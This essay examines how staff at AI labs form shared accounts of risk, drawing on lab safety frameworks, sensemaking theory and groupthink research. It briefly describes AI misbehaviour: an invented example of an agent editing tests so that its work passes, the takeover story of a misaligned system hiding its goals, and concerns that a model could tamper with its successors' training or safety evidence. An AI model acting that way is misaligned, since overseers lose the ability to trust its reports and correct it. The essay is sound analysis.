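# How shared risk narratives form inside AI labs and shape safety decisions

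## What a risk narrative is and which decisions it touches

A risk narrative is the account that people inside an AI lab share of the dangers of their own work. It covers what could go wrong, how likely it is and how soon, what rival labs will do, and what their own lab should do about it. A lab here means a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. All three publish policies on the catastrophes their models might cause while continuing to build them, and staff need some way to reconcile the two. Many different accounts can fit the evidence, because no disaster of the kind they worry about has happened yet and there are no past cases to count. Organizational researchers use the term "sensemaking" for the way a group settles on a common interpretation of such unclear situations.

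### The five parts

A risk narrative has five parts: the harm feared, its likelihood, its date, the expected conduct of rivals, and the lab's duty.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the risks by cause: deliberate misuse, competition that pushes companies or armies into unsafe use, accidents inside the organizations that build AI, and AI systems that escape human control. The risk that staff have in mind shapes their work. Someone who fears a bioterrorist asks how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests, while someone who fears a rogue system asks what the model can reach on the company's network.

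How bad a harm must be before it counts is partly a choice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes manipulation of public opinion as a risk category, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* because it did not fit the definition of severe harm.

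Labs publish very little about the likelihood of harm. Other dangerous industries use a risk tolerance, a ceiling on the probability of a harm of a given severity. US aviation rules, for instance, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that no AI developer had stated anything comparable. It argues that developers still set a tolerance through the safeguards they choose to build or leave out, but outsiders mostly cannot tell what it is.

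The date matters because safeguards take time to build. A lab can run a slow research programme if it expects dangerous capabilities in five years, but it has to use the safeguards it already has if it expects them next spring. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science" and that its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. At the time, it had no model in its highest danger class. Less than seventeen months later, in *Path to Astra*, the company put a model in that class for cybersecurity.

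A lab's beliefs about its rivals tend to be linked to its beliefs about its own duties, as in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others, and what the whole industry ought to do, which Anthropic will not promise to do alone. Anthropic justifies the change with the race argument, which holds that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world would be less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so the change in its commitments rests in large part on a forecast about rivals.

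### Why a probability is not enough

People who argue about AI risk often exchange estimates of a single number, the chance of catastrophe. Two labs can agree on that number and still act in opposite ways, as in this example with invented figures.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | AI systems escape human control | AI systems escape human control |
| Likelihood on the present course | 10% | 10% |
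| Date | Within five years | Within five years |
| Rivals, if this lab pauses | They slow down too | They carry on with weaker safeguards |
| Likelihood if this lab pauses | 6% | 13% |
| Likelihood if this lab speeds up | 12% | 8% |
| Duty | Do not build the thing that may cause the disaster | Bring the world's total risk down |
| Decision | Pause | Speed up |

Lab B gets from 10% to 8% by assuming that a longer lead would give it months for safety work before any rival reached the same level. Lab A thinks its rivals are racing mainly because it is. Each lab acts sensibly given what it believes, and an outsider who knew only the 10% figure could not have predicted either decision.

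Now suppose Lab A's staff adopt Lab B's view of the rivals and accept that a pause would raise the world's risk to 13%. They may still pause, because they hold themselves responsible only for what their own models do. The two labs would then agree on every figure in the table but disagree about their duty. On this question, Anthropic's 2026 rewrite moved from the risk of its own models towards the risk of the whole field.

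The 10% is a forecast for "the present course," so it also depends on guesses about how fast each lab will go and how much care it will take. Those guesses are part of the narrative, and they affect the number before anyone argues about what to do with it.

A written policy also differs from a risk narrative. It has an owner, a version number and a procedure for changing it, and colleagues can believe something other than what it says. The Anthropic policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Policies also contain phrases that people must interpret before applying them. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has become dangerous. Two teams with different narratives could apply those words faithfully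 and reach different conclusions.

### Safety frameworks, thresholds and system cards

The general name for such a policy is a safety framework. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the basic approach early on: set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause development or release if the safeguards are not in place. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that recurring elements include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some form of oversight. According to Campos and colleagues, thirteen more developers, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union now require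 some of their contents by law.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter safeguards. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. For biology, a model is High if it gives a novice real help in making a known biological threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

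OpenAI first used that clause with Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was revising the framework after Astra neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that further evidence showed the model met that level. The 2025 framework therefore describes the rules OpenAI worked under up to that summer, and the company was already revising it when the top threshold first applied to a model.

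Some thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic has one for AI that automates AI research. One test for whether it has been crossed is that progress is twice as fast as before and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic revised the wording in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A system card is the report on tests and risks that a lab publishes with a new model. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the company's released models and some that only staff use, and the company has to explain in it why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Risk Reports are more useful for studying risk narratives, since a system card need not go beyond test results.

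### From training to release

A lab trains a model by using computers to adjust its internal numbers. The model first learns to predict large amounts of text well, and is then rewarded for succeeding at set tasks, which is called reinforcement learning. Once the model is finished or nearly finished, employees use it to write code and run experiments. After that, the lab may release it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* follows the same three stages. The company aims to contain the model in a sealed environment during research, test and watch its behaviour during staff use, and guard against misuse and misbehaviour at scale after release.

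Outsiders have traditionally focused on a model's release, but the earlier steps have become harder to ignore. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited group of staff a model built for long tasks, saw failures that its tests had missed, and paused access. A model that staff use may also operate close to the systems that produce the next one. Anthropic is concerned, among other things, that a model could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge during development and that practice has not kept up. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents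 before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind other hazardous industries use.

The two best-documented labs have similar formal rules about who decides. At OpenAI, researchers run the tests and compile the results. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews them and can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. Company leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The value of that power is disputed.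 Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the right to halt a release.

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues check it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. However, the board and the trust must both approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

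OpenAI's own rule lets it relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully add to overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the rival. A shared belief about competitors can influence decisions more under Anthropic's rewrite, because it depends on what rivals would probably do rather than on what one has already done. That may be why Anthropic asks for the extra signatures.

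In both companies, one or two people make the final decision, so their version of the narrative influences it more than the average employee's does. Other staff influence the decision mainly at an earlier stage, when they choose the tests and write the reports that reach those people.

### How anyone outside can know

Much of the record comes from the labs, and companies publish what suits them. Their documents are good evidence of the official position and weaker evidence of what staff believe. They are most useful when the text changes or when a company reports something to its own discredit. Anthropic (2026) keeps past versions of its policy online, with marked-up comparisons for recent ones, so readers can see which promise the company dropped. OpenAI reported the failures during staff use. Redaction limits this evidence, since under the July 2026 policy at least 200 Anthropic employees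 see the complete Risk Report but the public sees a redacted version.

Journalists can report what official texts leave out, usually by promising not to name their sources. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes senior researchers who pushed OpenAI towards accepting regulation. One source close to the US administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" the company, while a White House official called it an incredible partner. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must put safety first to keep their best people. Reporters hear most from staff who like to talk. Everyone quoted or described here also has a stake in the story, and readers who don't know their identities cannot allow for it.

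People who leave speak more freely than people who stay. A resignation letter can describe arguments that no company would publish, but its writer has usually lost one of those arguments, and colleagues who were content with the outcome write no letters. Silence from inside a lab is also poor evidence of agreement, because those who stay have salaries, shares and friendships to protect. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi read as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate. Some current staff still speak out, as Anthropic employees did when they publicly backed Jacob Coxon's criticisms after he resigned in 2026. Anthropic has also committed not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

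Unlike the other sources, court records can include testimony under oath and messages written by people who didn't expect strangers to read them. But lawyers choose the exhibits to win a case, and the records cover the dispute and little of the everyday work around it. Academic interview studies could fill that gap, but there are only a few. They depend on volunteers, confidentiality agreements limit what those volunteers can say, and people tend to remember old decisions as more reasoned than they were.

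Embedded assessments, a newer source, may prove better than any of these. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the policy institute GovAI, observes that outside testers had mostly examined models through external interfaces before release, although much of the risk depends on how labs use and govern the models internally. It proposes giving independent evaluators the same access as an employee, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations for a first trial: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. The assessors will examine the models' alignment, the safeguards and the monitoring systems, so what they learn about how executives weigh competition and duty will be mostly incidental.

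## How staff turn scattered signs into a shared account of risk

Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist at the University of Michigan, developed most of the theory of sensemaking. *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (Weick, 2020) reduces it to a loop that runs from flux to hunches, words and actions, and then back to flux. Flux is the stream of events before anyone has interpreted it. People mostly get through it by habit, until a surprise interrupts them. They then pick out a few details, or cues, form a hunch about what those cues belong to, and put the hunch into words that others can repeat. They act on those words and change the situation, so they helped create some of the cues they meet next.

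Weick illustrates that last step with intensive care. Doctors expect most extremely premature infants to die, so they sometimes withdraw life support, and the deaths then confirm the forecast. Often nobody can say how likely a given infant was to live with full treatment. A belief about rival labs can work the same way. If a lab's staff expect a race, they bring their own release forward, the rivals hurry in response, and the staff take this as evidence that they were right to expect a race.

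### Why a plausible account is enough

Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld wrote in 2005 that sensemaking is "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". People settle for a plausible account because they need one before they can act together, and they can rarely get an accurate one in time. The same cues usually fit several stories, and people can often find out which is right only by acting and looking back. People also favour a story that lets them keep most of what they already believed, an idea Weick borrows from the philosopher William James.

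Colleagues can coordinate without holding exactly the same story, as long as their versions are similar enough. Two engineers can both support delaying a release, one because she fears a bioweapon and the other because he fears a scandal. They may not discover the difference until their fears lead them to opposite decisions.

Identity matters because staff are themselves part of the account they give of risk, so they look for one in which their own conduct fits who they think they are. A researcher who joined a lab to make AI safe will find it easier to read an alarming test result as a reason to do more safety work there than as a reason to leave.

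Staff's shared account of a risk may settle most of a decision before anyone formally makes it. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, whose study of the case Weick admires, argued that what mattered was what the pilots took the helicopters to be, and that it was a mistake to ask why they "decided" to fire. Likewise, explaining a lab's release decision may require looking at how staff understood the risk before the executives met.

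### The fire at Mann Gulch

The best-known application of the theory is Weick's (1993) study of a forest fire, *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, which took its facts from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. On 5 August 1949, in 97-degree heat, fifteen smokejumpers parachuted into Mann Gulch, a small valley in Montana. The spotters on the plane expected a "10:00 fire", the crew's slang for one that would be under control by ten the next morning. The crew's radio broke in the drop. On the ground they met a ranger, Jim Harrison, who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours.

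The foreman, Wag Dodge, worried that the thick forest near the landing site was a death trap. He had the crew cross to the other side of the gulch and walk down towards the Missouri River, where they would be safer. *Mann Gulch Fire* (Rothermel, 1993), a Forest Service reconstruction of the last twenty minutes, is the source for the times below. At about 5:45 p.m. Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch ahead of them. He turned the crew around and led them uphill, and eight minutes later he told them to drop their tools. Two minutes after that he stopped, lit a fire in the grass and urged the men to get into the patch it had burned, but none of them did. Dodge lay down in the ashes and lived. Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey escaped over the ridge, and the other thirteen died.

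Weick lists nine things that made less and less sense to men who expected a 10:00 fire. The flames across the gulch looked intense, but the jumper David Navon was taking pictures of them, and Dodge and Harrison had stopped to eat. The men took this calm as information about the fire, although Navon and Dodge may have known little more than they did. Then Dodge turned them away from the river, and most of them didn't know why, because only Dodge had seen the fire cross the gulch.

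An escape fire burns off the grass in one area so that the main fire has nothing to burn where the men lie down. Smokejumpers learned the tactic only after Mann Gulch, so the crew saw their foreman setting fire to what looked like the only way out, and his order to lie down in the burned area sounded like madness to them. Weick argues that by then they also had little reason to trust him. They barely knew him, the line had stretched so far that they could hardly talk to one another, and he had just told them to throw away their tools. In Weick's view, that order made the crew stop working as a crew, because a firefighter without tools no longer knows what he is there for.

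### What critics dispute

Weick blames the crew's "stubborn belief" that this was a 10:00 fire. Basbøll, in *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), checked that claim against Maclean's book and found that the book did not support it. According to Maclean, smokejumpers at the time called every fire they jumped on a "ten o'clock fire". The phrase expressed an attitude, and control by 10 a.m. had been Forest Service policy since the 1930s. Maclean also writes that the crew gave up on finishing by morning after about an hour in the gulch. Basbøll found no passage in which they ignored a warning, and he notes that they could not see the fire when it turned deadly. He also objects to Weick's blaming the deaths on a failure of leadership.

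The objection refutes the claim as Weick put it, but not a weaker version. Expecting a longer job is different from expecting danger, and according to Rothermel, both Sallee and Rumsey said the crew was not worried about safety when Dodge rejoined them at 5:40. Sallee had looked at the fire after landing and "decided it wasn't bad".

Rothermel's figures also suggest that the men's beliefs could have made only a limited difference. He estimates that the men sped up from about 170 feet a minute to 360 and then 400, on a steep slope in great heat. The fire sped up from 120 to more than 600. Once the men had turned around, few could have outrun it, whatever they believed. The Forest Service board of inquiry concluded that Dodge's fire would have saved them, and by Rothermel's estimate they paused beside it for fifteen seconds at most.

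Two men did interpret Dodge's fire. Sallee and Rumsey thought he meant it to shield them from the main one, so they climbed along its edge to the rocks at the top and found a gap. They had misunderstood him, but they took a route that worked because of it. This is hard to reconcile with a complete collapse of sensemaking. Enang (2023) contrasts Weick's account with a 2019 rereading by Introna, in which sensemaking is always present.

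Other researchers have criticised how the field uses the case. After 19 firefighters died in Arizona in 2013, Parrish, Clark and Holloway argued in *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* that scholars since Weick had neglected enactment, the step at which people's actions shape the situation they face. Holt and Cornelissen (2014) suspect in *Sensemaking Revisited* that Weick's reading has itself become a frame that later researchers apply out of habit, without questioning it. Their concern also applies to research on AI labs, because a researcher who arrives looking for staff who ignored warnings will probably find them.

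Weick's practical advice relies less on the disputed details. He wants people to believe and doubt what they know at the same time, citing a later firefighting protocol that calls for lookouts, communication, at least two escape routes, and safety zones. Lookouts and communication depend on the crew understanding the fire, while escape routes and safety zones are there in case it doesn't. A lab does something similar when it acts on its best estimate of a model's danger but decides in advance what would make it stop.

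### How leaders supply an interpretation

Leaders in an office have time to persuade others, which nobody at Mann Gulch had, and their attempts to steer how others interpret events are called "sensegiving". The standard source is Gioia and Chittipeddi's 1991 study, *Sensemaking and sensegiving in strategic change initiation*, which followed a large public university through the first year of a strategic change under a new president. The researchers used ethnography, observing the change as it happened instead of asking about it afterwards.

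They divided the year into four phases, which alternate between working out an interpretation and spreading it, as AcaWiki's summary of the paper explains:

- **Envisioning** is sensemaking. The president forms a picture of the university and of what it could become.
- **Signaling** is sensegiving. The president takes deliberate steps to get others to adopt that picture.
- **Re-visioning** is sensemaking again, now that the picture is public.
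- **Energizing** is a second round of sensegiving, intended to get the change moving.

The last two phases repeat. Gioia and Chittipeddi concluded that these two activities may be the best way to understand a chief executive's main role at the start of a strategic change. Their study covers only one case, and an easy one, because university staff can compare a plan for the university with what they see around them every day.

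Lab employees are often in a weaker position. If a chief executive tells an all-hands meeting that a rival is three months behind, hundreds of people receive the same cue, and hardly any of them can check it. The chief executive may also make the final release decision and control careers and budgets. Schildt and co-authors note that several reviews have found that the effects of power on sensemaking are poorly understood.

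### From a surprising result to a label

OpenAI withdrew a long-task model from staff after they saw failures that its tests had missed. This is a clear example of a surprise interrupting routine. Outsiders rarely see the steps between such a surprise and the company's published description of it, so this section illustrates them with an invented case.

Suppose engineers ask an AI agent to repair a program until it passes a set of tests, and the agent edits the tests instead. One engineer shows the log to colleagues, and somebody then gives the behavior a name. The log is a vivid example, but she chose it from perhaps thousands of runs because it was odd, so people who see only that log don't learn how often the agent behaves this way.

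| Label | Who takes it up | What they do | What they probably see next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug in the test setup | The engineers who run the tests | Lock the test files | The behaviour stops |
| Reward hacking, meaning that the model earns its reward in a way nobody intended | The training team | Change what training rewards | The behaviour becomes rarer on the tasks they retrained |
| Deception | Safety researchers | Search old logs for similar cases | More cases |

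All three labels fit the log. Each group's label determined where its members looked, so a month later each group would have new evidence that it was right. This is Weick's loop on a small scale. The group whose label reaches the executives also strongly influences whether the lab treats the event as something to fix or as a reason to delay.

Once senior decision makers have adopted a label for a situation, contrary reports from staff may not change it. Holt and Cornelissen recall Weick's study of the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, where decision makers continued to think of "a factory that's stopped", although this did not match what the workers were experiencing.

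### What insiders describe

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, wrote one of the fuller accounts of daily life there. Nearly everything ran on Slack, the workplace chat service, and French-Owen received about ten emails in that time. In such a company, a surprising result can reach many people within hours, in the words of whoever posted it.

The company also grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 that year, so by the end of it roughly two thirds of the staff or more had been there for less than twelve months. They could know about earlier safety disputes only from colleagues or the press. New employees in any organization have to ask about things that surprise them, and the answers they get are a large part of how stories continue to be told after the people who were there have left. At a company growing this fast, a few long-serving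 employees have unusual influence over what everyone else believes about its history.

French-Owen found more safety work at OpenAI than outsiders might expect. Most of it dealt with practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and less of it with an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. French-Owen also described the path to human-level AI as a three-horse race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and insisted that everyone at OpenAI was trying to do the right thing. Those remarks contain most of a risk narrative: the harms that matter, the rivals, and a group of well-meaning people. They come from one engineer who left on good terms, and they describe the company as it was in 2025.

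The journalist Jasmine Sun has talked to a wider range of people. She told the podcast host Qureshi in June 2026 that she had interviewed researchers at the leading labs off the record, for about an hour each. She asked what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades, and almost all said they had no idea. Libertarians and leftists alike expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years, an agreement Sun called a "quiet consensus".

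They agreed much less about why they were building it. Some were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity. Others thought the technology was coming whatever they did, or wanted to secure their own future before a "permanent underclass" formed. Sun also met influential people in the wider AI scene who were indifferent to whether humans stay in charge, though she doubted this view was common inside the labs. Her interviews fit the idea that colleagues need only overlapping stories to work together. They also suggest that a shared forecast of serious harm does little by itself to stop the work. Some of the interviewees were her friends, and the conversations were off the record, so nobody else can check how typical the answers were.

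### Recruits who already know the story

Many of the people who work on AI safety in labs come from the AI safety movement, a loose network of researchers, online forums and funders concerned that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. They bring a shared vocabulary and a main story about how that could happen. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts from this field between March 2023 and February 2024, partly because many of the field's opinions had never been written down and circulated only in places like "lunchtime conversations at AI labs". The most common account of an existential disaster was a takeover by misaligned AI, in which someone builds a highly capable system whose goals differ from its operator's, and the system gains control, perhaps after hiding the difference. Seven of the 17 accepted this story to some degree and two explicitly rejected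 it. The others may not have discussed it, since the interviews were loosely structured.

McLean had expected more agreement. Some participants worried more about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Several of them criticised the movement as too insular or lacking in independent thought. McLean sought a range of opinions, which may have raised the amount of dissent. But everyone interviewed at least partly accepted that AI could threaten humanity's future, and nobody from MIRI, an influential early AI safety organization, was available. The interviews are better evidence that the takeover story is well known than of how many people believe it.

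One participant, Daniel Filan, described how people can base their expectations of future AI on the most striking recent success. When AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was the exciting breakthrough, many people expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble it. Later they expected it to be a language model, and Filan wondered whether they were making the same mistake again.

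Recruitment also filters who joins a lab. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, applied to anyone who wanted to slow down or regulate AI. She thinks its main effect is to steer some young people away from careful work, which matters because talent is so scarce. Technical safety research seems to suffer less, partly because prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. If Sun is right, the cautious people who reach a lab are disproportionately technical researchers, and those who would have argued for going slower are more likely to work elsewhere.

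A ready-made story has advantages. A researcher who has spent years reading about AI systems that hide their goals may notice a suspicious line in a log that an ordinary software engineer would overlook. The story also helps colleagues decide what to do next without a long argument about first principles.

The drawback is that agreement becomes weaker evidence. If ten researchers all see the beginnings of deception in the same log, but they learned what deception would look like from the same few essays, an outsider should count their agreement as rather fewer than ten independent judgments. The same is true of ten product engineers who see a bug in the log after spending their careers fixing bugs. This can happen without groupthink, in which a close group's wish to agree overrides its judgment, because nobody in either group has to suppress a doubt.

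## How groups stop testing what they agree on

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, introduced the theory of groupthink in 1971 to explain how able people could agree on a disastrous plan. *Groupthink* begins with a question President Kennedy asked after the failed invasion of Cuba, "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis thought Kennedy's advisers were far too clever for stupidity to be the explanation. He argued that members of a close group under stress come to want agreement so much that they stop appraising their options realistically. They criticize their colleagues' ideas less and play down their own doubts, mostly without noticing.

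Much of the theory has done badly in tests, although it is an obvious candidate for explaining mistakes at AI labs, where small groups of like-minded people make large decisions while competing with close rivals. Two other mechanisms, hidden profiles and information cascades, can also lead a group to a unanimous mistake, even when its members don't mind arguing.

### From a close group to a bad decision

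*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) presents Janis's finished model of groupthink as a chain that starts with conditions that make people seek agreement. The main condition is cohesion, which roughly means that members like one another and value belonging to the group. Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Faults in the organization add to the danger: little contact with outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite option, no habit of methodical procedure, or members who share a background and ideology. Stress also adds to it, whether from an outside threat with little hope of a better answer than the leader's, or from low confidence caused by a recent failure, a very hard task or a moral dilemma.

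The drive for agreement produces eight symptoms, and Janis illustrated seven of them with the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed there to overthrow Fidel Castro. Cuban forces defeated them within three days. Kennedy had approved the plan after several meetings with advisers, including Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the historian Arthur Schlesinger.

| Symptom | Janis's example |
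|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | The group believed it could hide the American role, even after news of the plan leaked |
| Rationalizing away warnings | From the Vietnam War: advisers expected six weeks of bombing to bring peace talks, and if it didn't, another four weeks would |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Senator Fulbright voiced misgivings, and Kennedy moved on without asking for reactions |
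| Stereotypes of opponents | Advisers accepted that Castro's air force was feeble and his army weak |
| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt at once, and did not call on Schlesinger in the crucial vote |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger objected in a memo but asked only "a few timid questions" in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy, Rusk and the defence secretary held very different assumptions about the plan without realizing it |
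| Mindguards, who shield the group from unwelcome information | Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group |

In the final version of the model, the symptoms lead to seven defects in the way the group decides. It considers too few options and too few of its own objectives. It doesn't reconsider its preferred option when new risks appear, or look for ways to make the rejected options work. It seeks little expert information, favours information that supports its choice, and makes no plan for setbacks. These defects make a good outcome unlikely.

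Janis took his remedies partly from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy and largely the same advisers did much better. He wanted leaders to ask every member for criticism, accept it themselves, and keep their own preference quiet at the start. Outside groups under different leaders should work on the same question. Members should test the group's thinking on trusted colleagues in their own departments, and visiting experts should challenge it. Someone should play devil's advocate at each meeting. The group should sometimes split up to work separately, and should hold a "second-chance" meeting for remaining doubts before it commits. When a rival is involved, the group should also spend a long session on the rival's warning signals and possible intentions. That last remedy would apply to any lab that relies on the race argument. Janis conceded that these remedies take time, can hurt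 feelings and increase the risk of leaks.

### Later evidence on the Bay of Pigs

Schlesinger's silence is well documented because he described it himself and regretted it. It is less clear that a wish for harmony caused it, as the theory requires. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him that the president had made up his mind and not to push any further. That sounds more like deference to a leader than affection for a group. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports a reanalysis by Clark McCauley, who concluded that the advisers on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam had gone along in public without being convinced. In four other cases he classed as groupthink, members had come to believe in the decision.

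Kennedy's advisers also had bad information. After an internal inquiry of almost six months, the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, found that the planners had counted on the landing to set off an uprising, but the agency had "no intelligence evidence" that significant numbers of Cubans could or would join the invaders (summarized in National Security Archive, 2026). He also found that officials had misled the White House into believing that success was still likely. Even a group that liked to argue might have approved the invasion on that evidence. The agency's planners disputed Kirkpatrick's conclusions, and the operation's paramilitary chief, Colonel Jack Hawkins, put much of the blame on Kennedy's cancellation of air strikes. If Hawkins was right, the invasion failed partly because of a late change to the plan, and its failure is weaker evidence of how well the group had examined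 the original.

Some of the warnings did reach the government in writing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated an earlier version of the plan in February 1961, and the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba* includes the text. They gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success", but said this would depend on a sizeable uprising or substantial follow-on forces. They admitted that they knew the exiles' fighting ability only from second- and third-hand reports, and asked for an independent evaluation. Readers could take "fair chance" as approval or as a warning, depending on how hopeful they were about the plan.

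*Ships in the Night* (Gleijeses, 1995), a study of the Bay of Pigs based on newly declassified documents and interviews with participants, concluded that misunderstanding was central. The CIA and the White House "assumed they were speaking the same language" when they were not. This can happen without anyone suppressing a doubt, because people who think they already agree have no reason to ask whether they do.

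In 1998, Roderick Kramer, an organizational psychologist at Stanford, re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified files, oral histories and memoirs that Janis never had. He found that the desire to keep the group together mattered less than Janis had argued, and that Kennedy and Johnson had judged their options mainly by how much each might hurt them politically and damage their reputations. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers another reading, in which the advisers tried to outdo one another in taking extreme action against an enemy. These explanations can all be partly true, but they leave groupthink's best-known example as weak evidence that cohesion was the cause.

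### How the model has done in tests

The most thorough historical test came from Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992. They used published accounts of ten government decisions to rate how well each of a set of statements described each group, a technique called a Q-sort. They then compared these profiles with ideal profiles of groupthink and of careful, or "vigilant", decision-making. According to Esser, their results matched Janis's classification of his seven original cases. Tetlock and colleagues also classed the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink, but not two American rescue missions, the attempt to free hostages in Iran and the recovery of the ship *Mayaguez*. Both missions had disappointing results even though the groups had been fairly careful, so a disappointing result is weak evidence that a group discussed its decision poorly.

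Tetlock's team also estimated how strongly each step in the chain predicted the next. Faults in structure and procedure strongly predicted the search for agreement, which predicted the symptoms and then the defects. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weak predictors. An obvious weakness of the method is that most historians knew how the decisions had turned out, and some may have read Janis.

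Esser also reviewed eleven laboratory studies. Researchers mostly gave groups of students a problem to solve, and made some groups cohesive by putting friends together or by telling strangers that they were compatible. In some studies, they trained some of the leaders to push for their own solution. In four studies, groups with directive or power-seeking leaders used fewer facts or considered fewer solutions, and a fifth had mixed results. In three of four studies on procedure, poor procedures reduced disagreement or led to worse decisions, although in one of the three this result appeared only after the researchers regrouped their data. Kameda and Sugimori, for example, found that groups that had to agree unanimously made worse decisions than groups that used majority rule.

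The evidence for cohesion's role is much weaker. Three studies found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, the opposite of what Janis expected. A separate analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, though cohesion may do harm in large groups whose members are bound mainly by liking one another. Janis himself cited evidence that people who feel accepted show less outward conformity, but he argued that in groupthink they suppress their doubts inwardly, without meaning to. Defenders add that telling strangers in an experiment that they are compatible does not make them a real group. That objection is fair, but it is not evidence that cohesion contributes to groupthink.

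Of the sources here, only Park (2000), *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, tests the whole of Janis's groupthink model, with all 24 variables. Park videotaped 64 newly formed groups of four, coded their discussions, and confirmed two of 23 predicted links. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, points out that seven of the others were statistically significant in the opposite direction, a result Park describes in his summary as "only partially correct". A weak experiment would have produced mostly non-significant results, so the seven reversals are harder to attribute to weakness in the experiment. Still, Park's participants were playing roles with people they had just been grouped with, while Janis was writing about colleagues who faced real danger together.

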